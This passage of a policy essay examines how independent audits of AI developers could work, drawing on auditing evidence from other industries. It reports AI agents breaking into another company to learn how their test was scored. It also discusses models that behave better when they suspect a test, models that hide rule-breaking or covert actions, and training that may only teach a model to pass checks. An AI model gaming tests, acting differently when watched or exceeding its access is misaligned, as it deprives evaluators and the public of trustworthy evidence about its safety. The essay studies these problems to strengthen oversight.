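However, METR investigated after the break-in, so its work shows that outsiders can explain a failure, which is easier than finding one in advance. OpenAI also had strong reasons to cooperate once its agents had attacked another company. It might be less forthcoming about a problem that no outsider had noticed.

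Altman promised evaluators employee-like access after details of the attack had emerged. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made such an attack foreseeable. Neither response can be attributed entirely to METR's report, because the break-in would have caused alarm without it.

### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is or may be in a test. If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, an honest assessor with full access can still reach the wrong conclusion, just as Volkswagen's defeat device misled emissions testers.

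Models could already recognise many tests in 2025. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one random record of each kind, the best model would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

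Models' ability to recognise tests matters most if it changes their behaviour. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from the user. Across 26 kinds of test, OpenAI's o3 model took such actions 13% of the time before the training and 0.4% afterwards. But the researchers found causal evidence that models acted covertly less often when their reasoning showed awareness of a test than when it did not. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models getting better at spotting tests.

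A model's behaviour can also depend on who appears to be asking. Krywko describes an August 2026 study in which Transluce kept tasks the same but changed the apparent identity of the user. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI developer. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer models no longer did, which makes the change in behaviour harder to detect.

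High rates of suspicion are easy to misread. Suppose that in 96% of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, the model considers that it might be in a test.

This doesn't mean that the model concludes it is being tested 96% of the time, or that it behaves badly otherwise. The 96% figure also doesn't show how often the model considers a test possible during ordinary work, which matters just as much. If it does so in 90% of real tasks, it can't reliably limit its good behaviour to tests. If it does so in only 1%, it could behave well in almost every test and differently in nearly all its real work.

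Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere if the model suspects it is being tested. Bad behaviour is still strong evidence of a problem, since suspicion evidently doesn't always restrain a model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to learn how their test was scored, so they presumably knew they were in one. A low rate of stated suspicion wouldn't be very reassuring, because a model may recognise a test without writing this down.

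Chiodo suggests sampling how models behave when they don't detect that they are being observed. The engineers who exposed Volkswagen did something similar by testing cars on the road. Apollo will look for attempts by models to undermine human control when OpenAI uses them internally. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. It can also miss rare problems. If a model did something dangerous in one of every 100,000 tasks, an assessor would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

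## Which lessons carry over to AI and which do not

A convincing experiment on audits of AI developers would be difficult. The Gujarat trial had 473 plants to divide into two groups, but only six companies have signed the White House accord. Even if three of the six got reformed audits and all did better than the other three, that would happen by luck one time in 20, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six. Predictions about AI audits therefore depend on evidence from other industries, and on how closely AI developers resemble the companies studied there.

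### Similarities

*Outsider Oversight* draws on audits of companies' environmental, social and governance records. It warns that AI audits could have the same problems, including conflicts of interest, unclear scope and companies that ignore the results.

Conflicts of interest are already visible in AI audits. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would evaluate its models and that Anthropic would pay for the work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that no customer uses Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, on a larger scale than Accenture. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories published the same day, calls for evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture seems to fail this condition. Anthropic said that pooled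 or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

Some buyers will want only the certificate, though probably not for every risk. In Chile, lenient vehicle inspections increased pollution but not road accidents, perhaps because drivers want their own brakes to work. A bank that uses a model to answer customers has a reason to want a strict test of its accuracy, but loses little if the same model helps a stranger make a weapon. Pressure from buyers will probably be weakest for harms that fall on other people.

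Auditors of AI can also check procedures more easily than results, and they have a better reason to focus on procedures than auditors in most industries. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on procedures, such as whether a company's monitors cover every use of its models. Auditors therefore have to check procedures, but the mixed results of ISO 14001 give little reason to trust an audit that checks nothing else.

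### Advantages for AI auditors

A developer can keep an exact copy of a model and let someone else test it months later, whereas Gujarat's backcheckers had to assume that a plant had changed little since the auditor's visit.

Computers can also log what a model did. If the logs are complete, an assessor could randomly sample last month's tasks.

Some assessors are non-profits that refuse developers' fees, but critics doubt that this makes them independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) finds the same people on the boards of several assessors. Many of these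 organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a charitable movement that treats AI catastrophe as a priority.

The social ties seem the more serious problem, because an auditor who refuses a fee can still be unconsciously biased towards people they like. Donors who fear a catastrophe have little reason to want a lenient report, but they could influence which harms get tested, for example by favouring tests for rogue AI over tests for discrimination.

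### Disadvantages

Frontier assessors have very few clients, which can make concern for reputation a weaker check on them. The earlier audit firm had 1,000 clients worth $10,000 each. Shading one report gained it $5,000 on average, while the 2% chance of exposure cost it $200,000 on average. If the firm instead had five clients worth $2 million each, its business would still be worth $10 million, and the risk of exposure would still cost it $200,000. But if a client had an even chance of leaving after a bad report, shading that report would gain the firm $1 million on average, so concern for its reputation would no longer protect the public.

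AI auditing also lacks settled standards. Gujarat's law set a numerical limit for each pollutant, so a false reading was unambiguously false. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association of AI developers, reported that few outside organisations could do rigorous assessments, and that a lack of technical standards could make their methods inconsistent. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Anthropic's engineers concede in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. An assessor who wants to please a developer can therefore choose an easy test and report the result truthfully, much as TÜV SÜD chose optimistic figures for the dams it assessed.

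An ISO certificate lasts three years, but Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. Desai (2026), whose firm sells AI assurance, describes in *Schellman CEO* a new service for AI agents that combines a SOC 2 report with quarterly technical tests. Quarterly testing is a big improvement on yearly visits, but a developer that updates its product every two weeks would still release about six updates between tests.

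The worst harms may also be too rare to expose a bad auditor. Suppose the models that a strict auditor approves have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and those that a lenient one approves have a 3% chance. The strict auditor has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe and the lenient one has a 74% chance, so a clean record would hardly help anyone tell them apart.

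Smaller failures are more common and could expose a bad assessor sooner, if outsiders heard about them. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public learned about the July hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies disclosed them. Compulsory incident reports would give outsiders evidence on which to base an assessor's reputation.

### Private auditors or public inspectors

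Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, supervised by a non-profit modelled on the board that inspects American financial auditors. The government would have the final say on its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would work under standard terms, so that developers couldn't shop for a lenient auditor, and people moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting their new jobs. The argument for private auditors is that governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed to do all the work themselves.

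The evidence from financial auditing supports inspecting the auditors, but the board that inspected them could check their work against established accounting rules. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) proposes creating boards to write such rules for AI, covering the whole development process as well as the finished product. Without these rules, the supervisor would have no agreed standard for judging AI audits.

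The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) is more wary of the whole approach. It warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the main causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. Its example is New York's hiring law, which seems to have been too narrow to change much. These warnings matter most if an audit can also help a company in court, because the company could then gain legal protection from an audit that examined only the safest part of its system.

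In October 2026, Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* asked whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluation would create meaningful oversight. SE Gyges had already argued that it would not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges contrasts METR with the government regulators who supervise banks.

Random state inspections reduced injuries in California, which supports the case for public inspectors. But public inspectors can also be weak. New York City's department missed most of the potential problems that the state's auditors found in the same companies' bias audits.

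The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) raises another objection, that recent Supreme Court decisions have made American federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. It proposes a compromise in which a federal clearinghouse accredits private auditors and assigns them to developers.

The consequences for a company that ignores an inspector may matter more than who employs the inspector. The Bangladesh Accord's engineers were private, and most factory owners made the repairs the engineers demanded because brands could stop buying from factories that refused. METR's staff could know everything about a dangerous model and still have no way to delay its release.

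### Choosing and paying the assessor

Assigning auditors has good support, because it was part of the package that made Gujarat's audits more accurate. The main obstacle in AI is a shortage of auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government-backed institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. These organisations also focus on different risks, with SecureBio covering biological risks and Apollo mainly deception, so a random draw for one subject might have only one candidate.

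Assignment would still help in that case, because the developer couldn't replace the assessor after a bad report. But companies would fund the clearinghouse through voluntary fees. If a developer could also opt out when it disliked its assessor, this benefit would disappear.

The same package included paying auditors from a central pool, and the cost of doing so in AI looks manageable. If each assessor cost, for illustration, $400,000 a year including computing, 300 assessors would cost $120 million a year. By comparison, Anthropic alone expects to put at least $200 million a year into its partnership with Accenture.

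Someone would have to run the pool, however, and rivals who set up a joint fund can face problems under competition law. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests an independent manager, as the AI Safety Fund initially had, and clear rules on who qualifies for the money. Whoever writes those rules could exclude assessors they find inconvenient without altering a report.

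Brundage and colleagues also consider having insurers pay for audits, since insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. The closest evidence comes from credit ratings, which seemed to be inflated when the rated companies paid for them. But an insurer has no financial reason to care about damage beyond its policy limit. If it covers the first $500 million, it loses the same amount whether the total is $1 billion or $100 billion. Insurers may also exclude AI from their policies altogether, so Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on requests for such exclusions.

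Business customers could pay instead, but each would prefer to read a report that another had bought, as investors did with credit ratings.

### How a backcheck would work

The Gujarat package also included backchecks, which are easier for AI because a model can be copied. If an assessor tests whether a model breaks rules and hides this from the user, a supervising body can check the assessor's report by repeating the tests on a copy of the model.

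1. The body collects 1,000 tasks that tempt a model to do this and splits them at random into two sets of 500. The assessor uses one set on every model it tests. The body keeps the other secret.
2. The developer freezes a copy of the new model, along with its settings, tools and safeguards. The body records a digital fingerprint of the files so that nobody can change them unnoticed.
3. The assessor runs its 500 tasks and reports that the model hid rule-breaking in 10 of them, or 2%.
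4. The body then draws lots to decide whether to check this report. If it does, a second team that the developer didn't choose runs the secret tasks on the frozen copy and scores them by the same rules.
5. The second team also reruns the assessor's original tasks.

Suppose the model hides rule-breaking in 30 of the secret tasks, or 6%. If the two sets of tasks were equally hard for the model and the assessor's report was right, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The rerun helps explain the gap.

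| Original tasks, rerun | Secret tasks | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | The report was accurate for tasks of this kind |
| 6% | 6% | The assessor made a mistake or shaded the report |
| 2% | 6% | The assessor was honest, but the model had learned the original tasks in training |

The last result is plausible, because Brundage and colleagues report that developers often won't commit to keeping test data out of training. The rerun also protects an honest assessor from blame.

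Testing a model over an ordinary internet connection would be much less reliable than testing a frozen copy. Developers may update a model during a test, limit how many questions a tester can send, or switch to a weaker version without notice when their computers are busy. A frozen copy avoids these problems, but the testing body still has to run its secret tasks without showing them to the developer.

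Partial solutions exist. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test in which Google can't see the evaluator's questions. It also describes a confidential biosecurity test whose secure computation took just over a minute. MLCommons, an industry consortium, keeps reserve questions for its safety benchmark so it can replace those in use.

Gujarat checked 20% of its auditors' readings. Frontier developers release few enough models that the body overseeing AI audits might be able to check every important assessment. Paying assessors for accuracy would be harder, because Gujarat based that pay on ranking auditors against one another, which wouldn't make sense for four assessors who each test something different.

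A backcheck also fails if the model recognises both sets of tasks as tests. Both teams would then find 2%, however the model behaves in real use. The second team should also examine a random sample of real tasks from the logs. Even then, rerunning a model wouldn't let the team recheck a judgment about the company, such as whether managers would stop a profitable release.

### Access without notice

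Surprise inspections found more faults than announced ones in Las Vegas restaurants but not in Danish hospitals. At an AI developer, an outsider can't examine an internal model unannounced, because someone has to issue an account and approve the access. An assessor who already works there with permanent access to the logs could choose what to read each day without warning anyone.

Assessors can test public products through ordinary accounts without saying who they are. Brundage and colleagues note that giving assessors special treatment would spoil a test of how well a company catches misuse, such as a harmful job split across several accounts. Because such a test may break the company's terms of use, they propose legal protection for people who test systems in good faith.

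### Published reports and staff complaints

Compliance in Cambodia's clothing factories rose after Better Work began naming those that broke key rules. An AI report is harder to publish in full because, as Anthropic argues, some of the evidence could help criminals or reveal commercial secrets. Cotra replies that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgments whose basis nobody can see. A law could at least require developers to publish the scope, main conclusion and refused requests of every assessment by a fixed date. That would prevent the selective publication seen in New York, even if much of the evidence stayed private.

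*Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* also describes a dilemma in grading a developer that refuses access. If assessors give their best guess, a developer with bad results does better by hiding them. If they mark the developer down for refusing, the grade no longer reflects what they believe. AI Lab Watch, a project that grades developers, once gave Google a low security score because Google had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then found the project less credible. Publishing a best guess and a separate grade for access would keep the penalty for refusing out of the assessors' estimate.

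Staff may know about problems that don't appear in any log. Workers brought hundreds of complaints to the Accord. But an AI company could easily guess who complained, because perhaps five engineers know about a skipped safety test, whereas any of 500 workers could report a locked exit. Assessors have also had little contact with staff. Brundage and colleagues knew of only one staff interview in the outside assessments done by January 2026. A complaint channel would need to reach someone outside the company who can investigate without revealing details that identify the source.

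### Required repairs and liability

Failing Gap's audit led a factory to improve its next score only once the factory could lose orders. AI developers have millions of customers, few of whom could do comparable damage by leaving. Governments are an exception, and Brundage and colleagues want them to require audits when they buy AI for uses such as defence and health. The European Commission's fines could also make it expensive to ignore an audit finding.

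Fixing a problem may also be difficult. Anyone can unlock a fire exit and check that it opens, but a developer that trains a model to stop cheating may only teach it to pass the test. Cotra says it is hard to tell from the published results which has happened. Until that is easier to tell, an order to limit a model's use or delay its release would be easier to enforce than an order to fix its behaviour.

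Evidence that liability makes auditors stricter is thin, and TÜV SÜD responded to the Brumadinho dam collapse by ceasing to inspect such dams. A $1 billion claim would deter an AI assessor with $20 million in assets no more than a $20 million claim would, since either would ruin it.

Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who follow established best practice, while making sure victims still have someone to sue. This protection will be hard to apply while best practice is unsettled. A narrower rule could make assessors liable for false statements about their own work, such as which version of a model they tested and what access the developer refused. A court could check those statements against the logs and the frozen copy without deciding whether the assessor should have foreseen a catastrophe.
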